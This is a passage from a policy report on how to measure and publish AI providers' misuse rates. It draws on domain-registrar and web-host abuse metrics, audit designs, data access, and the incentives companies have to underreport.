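The first estimate makes hosts with many unused addresses look safer. The second is distorted by companies that put thousands of websites on one address. The third makes free hosts look too small because all their users share a few domains.

The researchers ranked the hosts by each type of abuse under each size estimate, then combined the rankings as if they were votes. Only 7 of the 20 worst hosts in the combined ranking stayed in the top 20 under all three size estimates. When the researchers changed the numerator to count abusive internet addresses instead of pairs of domains and addresses, 16 of the 20 stayed in the top 20. The choice of denominator therefore mattered more than the unit of abuse. Combining rankings makes the result less dependent on any one size estimate, but it discards the size of the differences between hosts. It also would not remove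 an error that all three estimates shared.

Tajalizadehkhoob, Böhme and colleagues (2017), in *Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?*, asked how much of the difference between hosts comes from their size and type of business, and how much from their own security efforts. Their model predicted the number of phishing domains at each of 45,358 hosts in 2015. Its inputs were the three size estimates and the share of a host's domains on addresses that hosted more than ten domains. A high share indicates that the company sells cheap shared hosting.

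The model explained 84% of the variation in phishing counts. The number of addresses alone explained 22%, and the three size estimates together explained 83%. Adding the type of business to the size estimates raised this by only about one percentage point.

The model predicts counts, so the 84% does not mean that size and business type explain 84% of the variation in hosts' phishing rates. More than half of the hosts had no phishing domains that year, and one had 11,455. A good measure of size will explain most of a difference that large, just as population explains most of the difference in burglaries between a village and a capital city.

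The other 16% includes chance, criminals' preferences and errors in the data, so it doesn't measure effort either, and the researchers did not measure effort directly. They paired 105 randomly chosen hosts with others that were nearly identical on the four measures, and collected details such as price, years in business and the share of sites that used WordPress, software that hackers often target. In this sample, these details explained 77% of the remaining variation.

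The 77% is much weaker evidence than the 84%. Only 82 hosts remained after the researchers removed pairs with missing data, and the model also had a separate adjustment for every pair and country. Its estimate for one factor, a country's level of digital development, was −165 with a standard error above 1,000, a sign that 82 hosts were too few for so many factors. These results don't justify concluding that effort explains only the last few percent.

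Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues concluded that phishing rates reflect "an overall bad harvest" more than a few careless hosting companies, but that this does not prove there are no bad hosts. Most phishing sites in their data were probably hacked, so their results are weaker evidence about criminals who are themselves the customers. Registrars' choices seem to matter more. Nosyk and colleagues found that free services such as web hosting were associated with 88% more malicious phishing domains, and strict registration rules with 63% fewer. AI providers are closer to registrars than to hosting companies, because people who misuse a model often open the account themselves.

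*Security Reputation Metrics* (Korczyński and Noroozian, 2023) describes another useful method, from research on internet service providers. Researchers count the infected computers at each provider per day and divide by its number of subscribers. The count must be daily because home internet addresses change, so a monthly count could include the same computer many times. Dutch providers that saw such comparisons subscribed to threat data and dealt with infections in their networks.

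### Two AI providers, two rankings

Suppose Provider A runs a popular chatbot, and Provider B sells access to its model mainly to software developers. Each publishes the following for the same period:

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 50 million | 1 million |
| Abusive accounts | 100,000 | 4,000 |
| Abusive accounts per 10,000 | 20 | 40 |
| Total use | 2 billion conversations | 40 billion requests |
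| Abusive use | 400,000 conversations | 2 million requests |
| Abusive conversations or requests per 10,000 | 2 | 0.5 |

Provider B's misuse rate is twice Provider A's per account, but a quarter of A's per conversation or request. In raw counts, A has 25 times as many abusive accounts as B, but a fifth as many abusive exchanges.

The two rates differ because customers use the services differently. The average account at A has 40 conversations, while the average account at B sends 40,000 requests, mostly from ordinary software. These harmless requests lower B's rate per request. An abusive account at B sends 500 abusive requests, compared with 4 abusive conversations at A, which suggests that B's offenders use scripts. B should look more closely at who signs up, and A should look more closely at what its model answers.

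The second comparison is also unfair, because a conversation usually contains several requests. If A's conversations average five requests each, A handled 10 billion requests. If each abusive conversation contained one abusive request, A's rate would be 0.4 per 10,000 requests, slightly lower than B's 0.5. If every request in those conversations was abusive, it would be 2. Nobody can rank the two companies on this measure until A counts requests or B groups its requests into conversations.

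### Accounts, conversations, tokens and agent tasks

**Accounts** are the best unit for asking how many customers misuse a service, and an account running a busy script counts only once. But the total must include only accounts that were active during the period. If only 20 million of Provider A's 50 million accounts were active, its rate would be 50 per 10,000, which is worse than B's. The total must also include accounts banned during the period, or it will have the same problem as the zone file.

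An offender who opens a new account after every ban will appear as many offenders in a monthly count. An AI provider can reduce this problem with the method for internet service providers, which is to count abusive accounts each day, divide by the accounts active that day, and average over the month. Someone who opens one account a day for 30 days then counts as one abusive account a day. An app with a million users behind one account remains a problem unless the app sends a code for each user.

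Conversations are a natural unit for chatbots, and one abusive conversation often corresponds to one harmful purpose. However, each provider decides when a conversation ends. A company that starts a new conversation after an hour of silence will have more of them than a company that waits a day, and its rate will usually be lower. Software that calls a model through an API may have no conversations at all. Providers would need a common rule, such as treating one user's requests as a single conversation until there is a 30-minute gap.

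**Tokens** are the word fragments that models read and write. Providers already count them for billing, but they are a poor measure of the opportunity for misuse. A scam email may take 200 tokens, while a coding assistant may read 200,000 to fix one bug. Suppose a provider's models give 1,000 harmful answers in a month while processing 100 billion tokens. If a new model's longer reasoning then triples the token count, the rate per token will fall by two thirds even if the number of harmful answers stays the same.

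**Agent tasks** are jobs that a user gives an AI agent, such as booking a trip or testing a website. If someone tells an agent to break into a company and it sends 300 requests to the model over two days, that is one abusive task. Counting it as 300 cases would repeat the problem of counting every web address on one phishing domain. One task may have 50 victims, so providers should report the number of known targets separately. They also need a rule for long tasks, such as counting a three-month task once in each month. An agent that starts ten others to help it should still count as one task.

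No unit suits every product. Conversations are best for chatbots, tasks for agents, and requests for other API use. If a company needs a single figure for all its products, the daily account rate is the best choice because it does not depend on conversation length or the number of steps an agent takes.

### Adjusting for the mix of customers

Two providers may have different misuse rates because they serve different people. In the next example, Provider C sells mostly to businesses, while most of Provider D's conversations come from free accounts. The rates are harmful answers per 10,000 conversations.

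| | Provider C | Provider D |
|---|---|---|
| Free accounts: share of conversations | 20% | 80% |
| Free accounts: rate | 4 | 3 |
| Business accounts: share of conversations | 80% | 20% |
| Business accounts: rate | 1 | 0.5 |
| Overall rate | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Rate if both had half of each | 2.5 | 1.75 |

Provider D has the lower misuse rate among both free and business users, but its overall rate is higher because it has a larger share of free users, who misuse the service more. When the last row applies the same mix of users to both companies, D has the lower overall rate. Health researchers use this method, called standardisation, to compare death rates between towns with older and younger populations.

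The result can depend on the mix the publisher chooses. If C did better with businesses and D with free users, one mix could favour C and another D. The publisher should therefore use the combined mix of all the providers and also publish the rate for each group, so that readers can apply a mix of their own.

Adjusting for differences between customers can also hide the effects of a provider's bad decisions. A provider chooses whether to offer free accounts and whether to check who opens them. If free accounts attract more misuse, someone deciding which company to investigate should know that, just as they should know that a registrar's low prices attract criminals. Adjusting for customers' countries or professions is easier to justify. Reports should give both rates, because the unadjusted rate shows where misuse happens and the adjusted rate is better evidence of how well each company handles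 similar customers.

A model like the one for web hosts would not work for AI providers. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues had more than 45,000 companies, but there are only a dozen or so large AI providers, so a model with four factors could fit the data well by chance. Standardising over a few broad groups is more realistic. Product and account type would be a good start, perhaps with region added where there are enough cases. Too many groups would leave some with only two or three cases.

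A simpler alternative from the domain industry is to compare similar companies only with each other. In 2023 the DNS Abuse Institute put country endings in a separate table from generic ones. CircleID's *A New Phase of Measuring DNS Abuse* (2023) explains that none of the country endings listed would have appeared in a combined table of the highest rates. Separate tables make comparisons fairer, but readers who see only the country table may not realise that its worst entries have much lower rates than the worst generic ones. Separate tables for chatbots, API services and agents should therefore use the same scale wherever the units allow it.

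### Which rates to publish together

A provider should publish a small set of figures for each category of harm, after correcting for detection errors:

| Figure | What it helps to judge |
|---|---|
| Harmful answers per 10,000 conversations, agent tasks or API requests, by product | How often the service supplies something harmful |
| Abusive accounts per 10,000 active accounts, averaged over the days of the month | How many customers misuse the service |
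| Median time from an account's first harmful answer to its closure | How quickly the provider acts |
| The first two rates for each customer group, and adjusted to a common mix | Whether differences in customers explain a gap between providers |
| Share of harmful answers from the ten worst accounts | Whether a few offenders caused a rise |

The median time should include abusive accounts that are still open, or a provider that never closes its worst ones will look fast.

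Providers should report attempted misuse in a separate row, in the same units as the other rows. They should also publish the numbers used to calculate every rate, including the totals they divided by. Then, if Provider A counts conversations and Provider B counts requests, readers can see that the rates are not comparable.

If a newspaper or regulator wants one number for a ranking, it should use the rate of harmful answers within one product type and one category of harm, such as fraud-related harmful answers per 10,000 chatbot conversations. It should show the account rate beside it, and if the two rates differ on which company is worse, it should report that difference instead of averaging them.

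## Access to data and the choice of publisher

Outsiders can check a registrar's abuse rate, but to check an AI provider's misuse rate they depend on what the company publishes or lets them inspect. Even in the domain industry, where ICANN's contracts made much of the data available, people have argued since 2018 about who may see the rest and whether published figures should name companies.

### What outsiders can find out

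Researchers who measure domain abuse combine four kinds of data.

Monthly reports from registries to ICANN show each registrar's size. They list how many domains each registrar holds under the registry's top-level domain and how many it created, renewed and deleted that month. ICANN publishes the reports free of charge after a three-month delay.

Comparing zone files from different dates shows which names have disappeared. Interisle found that only 49 of 528 blocklisted names under .gift had left the zone by September 2025. Access to the files has not always been smooth. A team that reviewed ICANN's security work devoted one recommendation of its draft report (hosted by ICANN, 2021) to problems with the service that distributes them.

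Registration lookups show the registrar, creation date and status of one name at a time. Zone files leave out the registrar, so researchers must look up every listed name, and registrars limit how many lookups they will answer. Bunton (2026), who runs the NetBeacon Institute, lists these limits as an obstacle to measuring how quickly registrars act. At one lookup a second, checking Interisle's 8.5 million names would take 98 days. Lookups also show little about the buyer. The data vendor WhoisFreaks (2026) found that 92.9% of contact details in the new registrations it collected in May 2026 were hidden.

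Blocklists supply the evidence of abuse. Some are free, but the makers of the largest sell theirs under licences that can stop buyers from sharing the entries.

Outsiders cannot see who paid for a domain, or how. They can ask a registrar for hidden contact details through an ICANN request service, which registrars join voluntarily. *Registration Data Request Service Usage Metrics* (ICANN, April 2024) gives an average wait of between five and six days for approved requests. The service may help someone investigating a single fraud, but it is impractical for studying millions of domains.

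Payment records would help to settle whether criminals buy domains with real money or stolen cards. Interisle thinks they often use real money. A registrar can get a refund from the registry by deleting a new domain within a five-day grace period, and registrars appear to delete far fewer domains this way than ICANN's penalty limits allow. That is weak evidence, because the owner of a stolen card may not notice the charge for weeks. Interisle argues more convincingly that a registrar that kept losing money to stolen cards would change how it sells. Outsiders also cannot see the terms on which registries subsidise retail prices, although they can read the prices themselves on registrars' websites.

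For AI use, outsiders have much less.

| What a researcher needs | Domain names | AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Each company's size | Monthly reports | User totals that companies choose to announce |
| A full list to sample from | Zone files | Nothing, except where answers are public, as Grok's were on X |
| Details of one case | Registration lookup | Cases the provider chooses to describe |
| Outside evidence of abuse | Blocklists | Police files and victims' reports, which seldom identify the model |
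| Customer and payment records | Registrar only | Provider only |

The user totals that AI companies announce are a poor match for their enforcement figures. OpenAI usually announces weekly users, and Google announces monthly users of its Gemini app. Someone who used ChatGPT once in January and once in May would count toward a half-year total but not most weekly ones, so dividing six months of child-safety reports by weekly users would mix two periods. A count of people also leaves out the requests that other companies' software sends through the API. OpenAI evidently has better figures, since it has estimated the share of its weekly users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

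AI providers can't simply publish their logs the way registries can share zone files, because the logs contain medical worries, business plans and other private matters, while zone files list domain names that their owners wanted people to find. If outsiders are to check a provider's misuse count, somebody has to read part of the logs on their behalf.

### The dispute over DAAR

ICANN started DAAR, the forerunner of Domain Metrica, in 2017. In July 2018 it published a paper on the system's method, along with reviews by two security experts it had engaged (ICANN, 2018). The reviewers were Marcus Ranum, a pioneer of the internet firewall, and John Bambenek, who worked for the security firm ThreatSTOP and had built threat lists of his own.

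ICANN asked the two reviewers to comment on the data and experiment with the system, but also to "validate the methodology" and attest to the quality of the blocklists. That is an odd request to make of reviewers, because it assumes their conclusion. Bambenek still criticised the system. According to ICANNWiki, an encyclopedia of the domain industry, his review pointed out that a little activity changed small registrars' scores too much. If one customer buys 50 phishing domains from a registrar that holds 1,000, the registrar's rate rises by about five percentage points. At a registrar with a million domains, the same purchase adds 0.005 points.

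ICANN invited comments until 24 August 2018. *Recommendation 9* (claffy, 2019), an email by an internet researcher on the team reviewing ICANN's security work, preserves many of the arguments. The registries' association complained that ICANN had not explained how it chose its blocklists or checked their quality over time. It also feared that ICANN would use the figures to discipline companies, even though they contained no actionable evidence about individual domains. ICANN's compliance staff had already said that they could not use DAAR's statistics alone for enforcement. At an ICANN meeting in 2021, people were still objecting that DAAR did not show whether companies had dealt with the abuse.

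ICANN answered the complaint about quality by saying that false positives were extremely rare, about 0.1% on some lists. claffy could not find out who had checked this, or against what. It also matters what the 0.1% is a share of. The lists are excellent if one listed name in a thousand is harmless, but if they wrongly include one in a thousand of all harmless names, they would contain roughly 250,000 errors among today's 252 million generic names. Rose and Aaron argue that list makers have good reason to keep errors low, since their lists protect billions of people. That is a fair reason to trust the lists in general, but it isn't a measurement of their error rate.

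Researchers had the opposite complaint, that the figures revealed too little. ICANN's *The Domain Abuse Activity Reporting System* (2019) describes the first monthly report, from February 2019, which gave only anonymous totals. ICANN said it did not name registrars because its contracts with blocklist makers prevented it and because it wanted more complete data and reliable measures first. claffy suspected a further reason, that nobody could reasonably expect ICANN to publish something that would damage the reputation of its own registries and registrars. ICANN also pointed out that these companies could monitor the blocklists themselves, but claffy objected that the companies' fees had already helped to pay for ICANN's copies.

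Partly because ICANN chose to buy data that it was not free to share, registries could not check the evidence against them and researchers could not see whom it concerned.

The review team's draft report of January 2021 recommended overhauling ICANN's abuse reporting to allow independent review. Domain Metrica meets some of the objections by letting companies see their own listed names. Other users can download data from ICANN with a script, but they still cannot see which registrars have the most listed names. When ICANN opened the system to everyone, it also dropped spam as a category until it could match the system's definition of spam to the one in its contracts.

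Anyone who measures AI misuse with a secret or licensed detector will face the registries' objection. The remedy is simpler than it was for ICANN because the provider already has the conversations in its records. The measurer can send the provider the identifiers of the conversations it counted, without revealing how the detector works, and the provider can look them up and dispute any it thinks were miscounted.

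### Naming companies

The NetBeacon Institute, then called the DNS Abuse Institute, began naming registrars and domain endings in June 2023. It names some with low abuse rates as well as some with high ones. It publishes the names a month after its overall totals and tries to contact every company first, so that the company can explain its figures, prepare a public statement or ask for help. To reduce the risk of false positives, it leaves some companies out of its tables and lists them in an appendix. It gives registrars their data on hacked domains privately.

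The disputed part is the institute's later rule of withholding the name of any company that was in the top ten for fewer than four of the past six months. Interisle publishes every name, and its quarterly tables show how fast abuse can move from one company to another. In the Cybercrime Information Center's *Spam Activity* (2026), the Russian registrar REG.RU rose forty places to 18th in one quarter, and its score went from 47 to 524. A registrar that led such a table for only three months would stay anonymous under NetBeacon's rule.

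Other registrars and the police most need to know about a spike while it is happening, because after four months the customer behind it may have moved elsewhere. It would be better to publish the registrar's name with the number of months it has spent in the top ten, so that readers can tell a lasting problem from a single bad month.

Hiding names would hardly work for AI providers, because there are only a dozen or so large ones, while ICANN has accredited about 3,000 registrars. If a top ten drawn from twelve companies left one name blank, readers would have three candidates and could probably guess the right one.

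Giving companies notice before publication would work well for AI, and two weeks should be enough. The provider could correct factual errors and add a comment to the published table, but it could not stop publication. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar arrangement for audits of AI companies, in which the companies have set opportunities to correct mistakes but no influence over the conclusions.

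### Who pays for the counting

Public Interest Registry, which runs .org, created the NetBeacon Institute. Six sponsors contributed data, money or help in kind to Interisle's study: the Anti-Phishing Working Group, the Coalition for Online Accountability, DomainTools, Meta, Spamhaus and SURBL. Interisle says the sponsors did not influence its methods or findings.

Most of these funders have something to gain. Interisle counted 100,110 malicious registrations under .org in 2025, which was 4.0% of new .org names and the 15th-highest total of any domain ending. NetBeacon uses fewer sources, so its counts are lower for nearly everyone, including .org. Spamhaus and SURBL sell the lists that Interisle relies on, so a widely read study based on those lists advertises their products. The Coalition for Online Accountability represents copyright owners, who want registrars to do more. Meta benefits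 if policymakers look for fraud in the domain system rather than on Facebook.

None of this shows that either set of figures is wrong. A better test is whether someone with the opposite interest could repeat the work. Anyone who pays for the lists could repeat Interisle's count. NetBeacon's is harder to repeat because it depends partly on KOR Labs' screenshots of pages that have since disappeared.

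In June 2026 the registrar EuroDNS called on ICANN's technical office to commission a new study to replace these rival figures. Registries, registrars and security researchers would contribute, and ideally web hosts and platforms too. The study would cover every stage of abuse, from registration to the content of the page, and would not rest on third-party complaint feeds or only on data that outsiders can obtain.

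Data from hosts and platforms would help, because blocklists contain little information about who could have removed a page first. But the companies under examination would supply much of the evidence and help to design the study, and outsiders could not repeat it. EuroDNS calls such a study independent, although ICANN's income comes largely from the same companies' fees. ICANN could reduce the problem by publishing results from public data and company data in separate tables.

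Similar conflicts would arise in publishing AI misuse rates. An association of AI companies, such as the Frontier Model Forum, would be in Public Interest Registry's position, and a security firm that sells misuse detectors would be in Spamhaus's position. A publisher could limit any one funder's influence by taking fixed multi-year sums from several funders with opposing interests and naming those funders beside the figures.

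### What the law requires of AI providers

Laws on advanced AI models mostly require companies to describe their precautions and report serious incidents.

| Law | Starts | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
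| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Annual independent audits, from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | August 2025 | Supply a safety framework to the EU's AI Office; report serious incidents |

The description of the New York duties comes from a summary by the trade publication The Paypers (2026), and that of the Illinois audits from a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). None of the duties in the table requires anyone to calculate how often people misuse a model.

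Incident reports cannot fill the gap. California's reports chiefly cover deaths, injuries and catastrophes, and the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. A provider whose model wrote a million phishing emails might have nothing to report. The reports also don't include a measure of total use.

Frontier safety frameworks offer an indirect way to get companies to publish misuse rates. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) explains that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promised in its framework to publish a misuse rate every quarter would therefore take a legal risk by stopping. An Illinois auditor might also be able to check the figure.

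Few companies are likely to volunteer. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a step, and some weakened earlier promises without explaining why. A company that promised to publish its misuse rate could likewise drop the promise before the rate became embarrassing. The scores measure only what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises.

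Legislators could start by requiring each large AI provider to report its active accounts, conversations, agent tasks and API requests every month. ICANN's contracts similarly make registries report how many domains each registrar creates, and nobody had to agree on a definition of abuse first. Researchers could then at least divide the misuse figures that companies already publish by these totals.

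### Four ways to open the records

Getting reliable counts of misuse requires more than totals, and there are four practical ways to do it.

| Method | Cost in privacy | Trade secrets at risk | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers fill in a standard template | Very low, since no outsider reads conversations | Size and mix of customers | A regulator or standards body writes the template |
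| Auditors sample logs on site | Outsiders read a few hundred or thousand conversations | How the detectors work | Accredited audit firms |
| A regulator demands data | High if the demand covers conversations | Anything the regulator asks for | The EU's AI Office or a state agency |
| A neutral body pools results | Very low, if it receives only counts | Each provider's figures, if the body leaks them | A non-profit or an industry association |

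A reporting template is the least burdensome option. The EU already has one for online platforms, and Anthropic has filled it in for some features of Claude.ai. Providers will object that monthly totals reveal too much to competitors. Registrars' monthly totals are already published, and Interisle still describes their market as intensely competitive. AI companies do have more to protect, because a rival could estimate their revenue by combining the number of requests with published prices. A three-month delay, like ICANN's, would make the figures less useful to rivals. A template cannot show whether the entries are true.

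Auditors can check a provider's reported misuse count by reading only a small share of the conversations it flags. Suppose a provider flags 30,000 conversations in a month and reports that 5,000 were real misuse, when the true number is 10,000. A small random sample of the flagged conversations would probably reveal the undercount.

1. Before the visit, the provider gives the auditor a digital fingerprint of its list of flagged conversations. If anyone later removes an entry, the fingerprint will no longer match.
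2. The auditor picks 400 conversations at random and reads them on the provider's own machines.
3. The auditor takes away only the tallies. Honest reporting would lead the auditor to expect about 67 real cases, but there will be about 133, a gap far too large to be chance.
4. The auditor compares the provider's total number of conversations with its billing and server records, in case the denominator is wrong.

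Estimating how much misuse the detector missed would still mean reading far more people's private messages.

Brundage and colleagues, who put misuse first among the risks auditors should cover, suggest letting a few auditors view the most sensitive material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise material that a company cannot share directly. The auditor would need to control the summarising model, since a company could instruct its own model to leave things out.

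Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The lowest matches the best current practice, and auditors working at it rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, an auditor could rule out serious deception, but nobody can do that yet. Anyone who publishes a misuse rate should therefore state the level of the audit behind it. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the conditions behind them change, so a rate that auditors checked in March should lose its approval if the provider replaces its classifier in April.

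Auditors have a conflict of interest when the company they examine pays them. The proposed remedies include disclosing financial ties, a waiting period before staff move between auditors and AI companies, and a supervisory body like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work if audits became common. Readers should weigh that interest as they would Interisle's sponsorship.

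Only a regulator can get data from a company that refuses to cooperate. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from providers of general-purpose models when it checks whether they comply. If officials demanded the conversations themselves, a government would hold a large store of private messages, which it might later use for other purposes or lose to hackers. Officials can avoid this by demanding counts and sending auditors to verify them. They should also ask every provider the same question for the same month, unlike ICANN's compliance department, which demands records case by case.

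A neutral body could collect every provider's counts and publish them together. If it published only totals, as Domain Metrica does, people could still work out individual providers' counts, because there are so few AI providers. For example, if only two companies offer a certain kind of product, each can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's.

The companies could even produce a total without trusting the body. Suppose three companies have 100, 250 and 400 cases. Each splits its number into three random parts that add up to it, so the first might split 100 into 730, −410 and −220. Each keeps one part and sends one to each of the others. Every company then adds up the three parts it now holds and publishes only that sum. The three sums add up to the true total of 750, and no company has seen another's number. However, the method cannot rank the companies or detect a false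 number, and two of the companies could work out the third's number by subtracting their own from the total.

Pooled totals would be enough to show whether AI-assisted fraud is rising across the industry. To compare providers, the public needs a named figure for each one, reported on a common template and checked on site by auditors. The neutral body should publish all the figures on the same day, so that no provider can wait to see the others' before deciding what to report.

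## Incentives to hide misuse and ways to reward finding it

Publishing every provider's figures on the same day stops companies from adjusting their numbers in response to their rivals', but each still gains from reporting a low number. Domain registrars are in a similar position, and researchers have studied their incentives for longer than those of AI providers.

### What a registrar earns from a criminal

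A criminal pays for a domain at registration. If the domain is suspended a week later, the registrar normally keeps the fee but can no longer recover the share it paid to the registry. Suppose a registrar makes 50 cents on a cheap domain and spends $1.50 of staff time on each abuse report. Investigating a report about a criminal's domain then turns a 50-cent profit into a one-dollar loss.

Sales schemes can make this worse. Aaron points out that volume discounts and rebates reward repeat bulk purchases, and that criminals buy in bulk and rarely renew, so they keep buying new domains. Victims bear the cost of the crime, which never appears in the registrar's accounts. But some registrars resist these incentives. Several grew in 2025 while keeping malicious registrations low, whereas five others sold half of the listed domains created that year.

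### What attracts phishers to a registrar

ICANN paid KOR Labs, the group that also counts domains for NetBeacon, to find out why phishers prefer some domain sellers. For the study, INFERMAL, Nosyk and colleagues started with 534,000 phishing addresses that three blocklists had reported between August 2023 and January 2024. They narrowed these to 28,000 domains that criminals had probably registered themselves, and kept the 14,474 for which they had details of the registrar's offer. For comparison, they sampled about 15,400 domains that were on no major blocklist.

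The researchers recorded 73 features of the registrars and domain endings, including prices, payment methods, free extras and identity checks. They tested some of these by hand, trying to open accounts with impossible phone numbers and adding names such as "facebook-login-page" to the shopping basket without paying. Only two registrars blocked the names that contained a brand.

Their first model compared 1,066 combinations of registrar and ending, holding the other features constant.

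| Feature | Malicious phishing domains |
|---|---|
| Discount larger by one dollar | 49% more |
| Registration price lower by one dollar | About 7% more |
| API for opening accounts or registering domains | 401% more |
| Cryptocurrency accepted | 30% more |
| Free web hosting | 88% more |
| Bank transfer accepted | 74% fewer |
| Email or phone checked before purchase | 70% fewer |
| Restrictions on who may register | 63% fewer |
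| Slower suspension | Almost no difference |

Some of these results depend on very few cases. Of the 14,474 domains, only 254 had free hosting available and only 235 had free security certificates available. Free certificates were associated with 81% fewer malicious domains, even though phishers have good reason to want them. This probably reflects the particular few registrars that gave certificates away.

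The second model matters more for a misuse rate because it estimates how likely a domain is to be malicious instead of how many malicious domains there are. Each dollar of discount raised the odds by only 1.3%, and restrictions lowered them by 19%. Price, payment method and speed of suspension made no clear difference. Discounts evidently attract many honest customers as well as criminals, though the particular registrar or domain ending also accounts for much of the variation in this model. A registrar that cuts its prices could therefore see far more abuse but only a slightly higher abuse rate.

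The finding on speed of suspension is weaker than it looks because Nosyk and colleagues counted a domain as a malicious registration only if it was suspended within a month of being listed. A registrar that ignored every report would have contributed few domains, so the study could not test whether neglect attracts criminals. The researchers also reported 768 domains to 22 registrars, and these were suspended after 70 minutes on average, compared with 61 minutes for domains they did not report. Phishers may care much more about whether a registrar acts at all than about whether it takes one hour or four.

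ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) warns that the percentages are correlations, and that the features are those a registrar offered, which buyers may not have used. No single feature determines abuse. Denmark's .dk and China's .cn both verify customers' identities, but .dk has little abuse while .cn is among the most abused domain endings. ICANN adds that checks did not appear to deter legitimate customers. However, the study did not count honest buyers who gave up, and Nosyk and colleagues accept that strict rules may deter some.

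### Better figures without less abuse

A company's abuse figure can improve in at least six ways while criminals carry on as before.

| What changes | Has it happened with domain names? | How it would show in the data |
|---|---|---|
| The company looks less | Some registrars ignore reports, but this cannot lower a count that others make from blocklists | Its own count falls while outside reports hold steady |
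| Someone raises the detector's threshold | Only possible; there is no known case of a list maker doing it to flatter a registrar | Flags fall, and reviewers confirm a larger share of the remaining ones |
| Someone narrows a category | Yes. ICANN's figures leave out spam and investment scams, though nobody has shown that the aim was a lower number | "Other" or untagged cases grow as the named ones shrink |
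| The company splits | Companies hold hundreds of accreditations, but a wish to hide abuse is unproven | The rate falls at one accreditation but not across the family |
| Bad customers move somewhere the figure does not cover | Yes, at Trustname | Domains leave soon after a report and reappear on lists under another registrar |
| Abusers let their domains age | Yes, under .bond and elsewhere | Newly listed domains are older, and last year's rate rises on a recount |

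Trustname was an Estonian registrar that advertised itself as "bulletproof" and had fewer than 1,500 generic domains. *“Bulletproof” registrar takes a bullet to the head* (Murphy, 2026) reports ICANN's allegation that the company confirmed one customer's domain was spreading malware, then gave the customer three days to move it to another registrar. Later counts assign a moved domain to its new registrar, so Trustname could have improved its abuse figure by helping the customer leave. *ICANN terminates two registrars over compliance and DNS abuse failures* (CADE, 2026) reports that Trustname received four breach notices between June and August 2026 and lost its accreditation in September.

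All six can happen at an AI provider, and the first two are much easier there. A registrar cannot tell Spamhaus to search less for abuse, but an AI provider runs its own detector and counts its own cases. An offender can also age an account by asking only harmless questions for three months, and so escape a detector that gives extra attention to new customers. Reviewers could spot this by comparing the ages of abusive accounts from year to year.

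### When looking harder looks worse

ICANN chose 21 domain endings for its latest registry audit. One criterion was ranking in the top 10% for reported abuse (ICANN, 2026). That criterion is sensible when outsiders do the reporting, but a regulator that chose AI providers by the misuse they report themselves would send its auditors to the companies that look hardest for it.

Suppose Providers A and B each give 1,000 harmful answers a month in ten million conversations. A finds 80% of them and B finds 20%, so A reports 800 and B reports 200. A then hires more investigators and bans more accounts, and the banned users move to B, where they get 300 harmful answers a month that they would have got from A. A now gives 700 and reports 560, while B gives 1,300 and reports 260. B has nearly twice as much misuse as A but reports less than half as much.

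Offenders do move elsewhere when one provider becomes stricter. Nosyk and colleagues cite earlier research on .cn, whose registry raised its minimum price from about 15 cents to $10 and tightened its rules, after which spammers switched to other domain endings. An AI provider that bans a fraudster gets no credit for the harm it prevents on its own service, and if the fraudster moves to a careless rival, that rival's customers may look worse. This is a reason to publish an industry total alongside the individual rates, since a ban that only moves an offender leaves the total unchanged. Providers could also tell one another about banned accounts, for example by sharing coded versions of stolen card numbers, but a customer banned by mistake at one company might then be unable to use any of them.

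Contracts under which the provider stores no conversations, which hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want, can lower the measured misuse rate. The provider may be unable to find misuse in these conversations but still count them in the total. If a fifth of the ten million conversations fall under such contracts and the provider finds no misuse there, a true rate of 1.0 per 10,000 looks like 0.8, and every new contract lowers it further. If the contract allows it, the provider can run its detector during the conversation and keep only the counts. Otherwise it should mark these conversations "not measured" and exclude them from the denominator.

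Publishing threat reports is one of the few ways providers benefit from looking for misuse. A report about catching foreign spies attracts press coverage and suggests to customers that the company is vigilant. But this rewards striking cases more than routine ones. Closing 500 accounts that write refund scams will get less coverage, even though it may teach the company more about how its service is misused.

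ICANN's enforcement offers a better example of rewarding a company for what it finds. ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Update* (2026) describes a registry that built new systems after a breach notice, then detected and dealt with more than 450,000 malicious domains within a few months. ICANN presented this as a success, but in a table of self-reported abuse the registry would have gone from one of the best entries to one of the worst.

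### What changed after the 2024 contract amendments

Judging companies by how they respond to abuse is one way to reward them for finding it. Several bodies have tried to measure how registrars and registries have responded to abuse since the contract amendments of April 2024.

The DNS Research Federation followed about 10,000 phishing and malware reports a day from September 2024 to May 2025. It checked whether the registrar or registry had disabled each domain.

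| | September 2024 | Early to mid 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled within 24 hours | 13% | 20% |
| Disabled within 7 days | 20% | About 55% |

The improvement over seven days is large, but the data start five months after the amendments took effect. Without figures from before April 2024, nobody can tell how much of the change the new contracts caused. The method also counts a domain as dealt with if its registration expired. Registries took 64% of the actions within the first day, and registrars overtook them only after 90 days. This suggests many registrars respond slowly even though they know more about the customer.

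NetBeacon's figures for the same kind of response are between 80% and 90%. It allows 30 days for a response instead of one or seven, and the federation believes it also counts action by web hosts. NetBeacon counts each domain once a month, while the federation counts a domain again each day someone reports it, so a domain that stays up for a week can lower the federation's figure several times. Two AI providers that behave the same way could report response times that differ just as widely.

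ICANN's own enforcement is small by comparison. Between April 2024 and early December 2025, it opened 463 investigations under the new duties, completed 37 plans to fix companies' procedures and issued four public breach notices. Most cases end privately before a notice, so the number of notices is not a measure of how many companies broke the rules.

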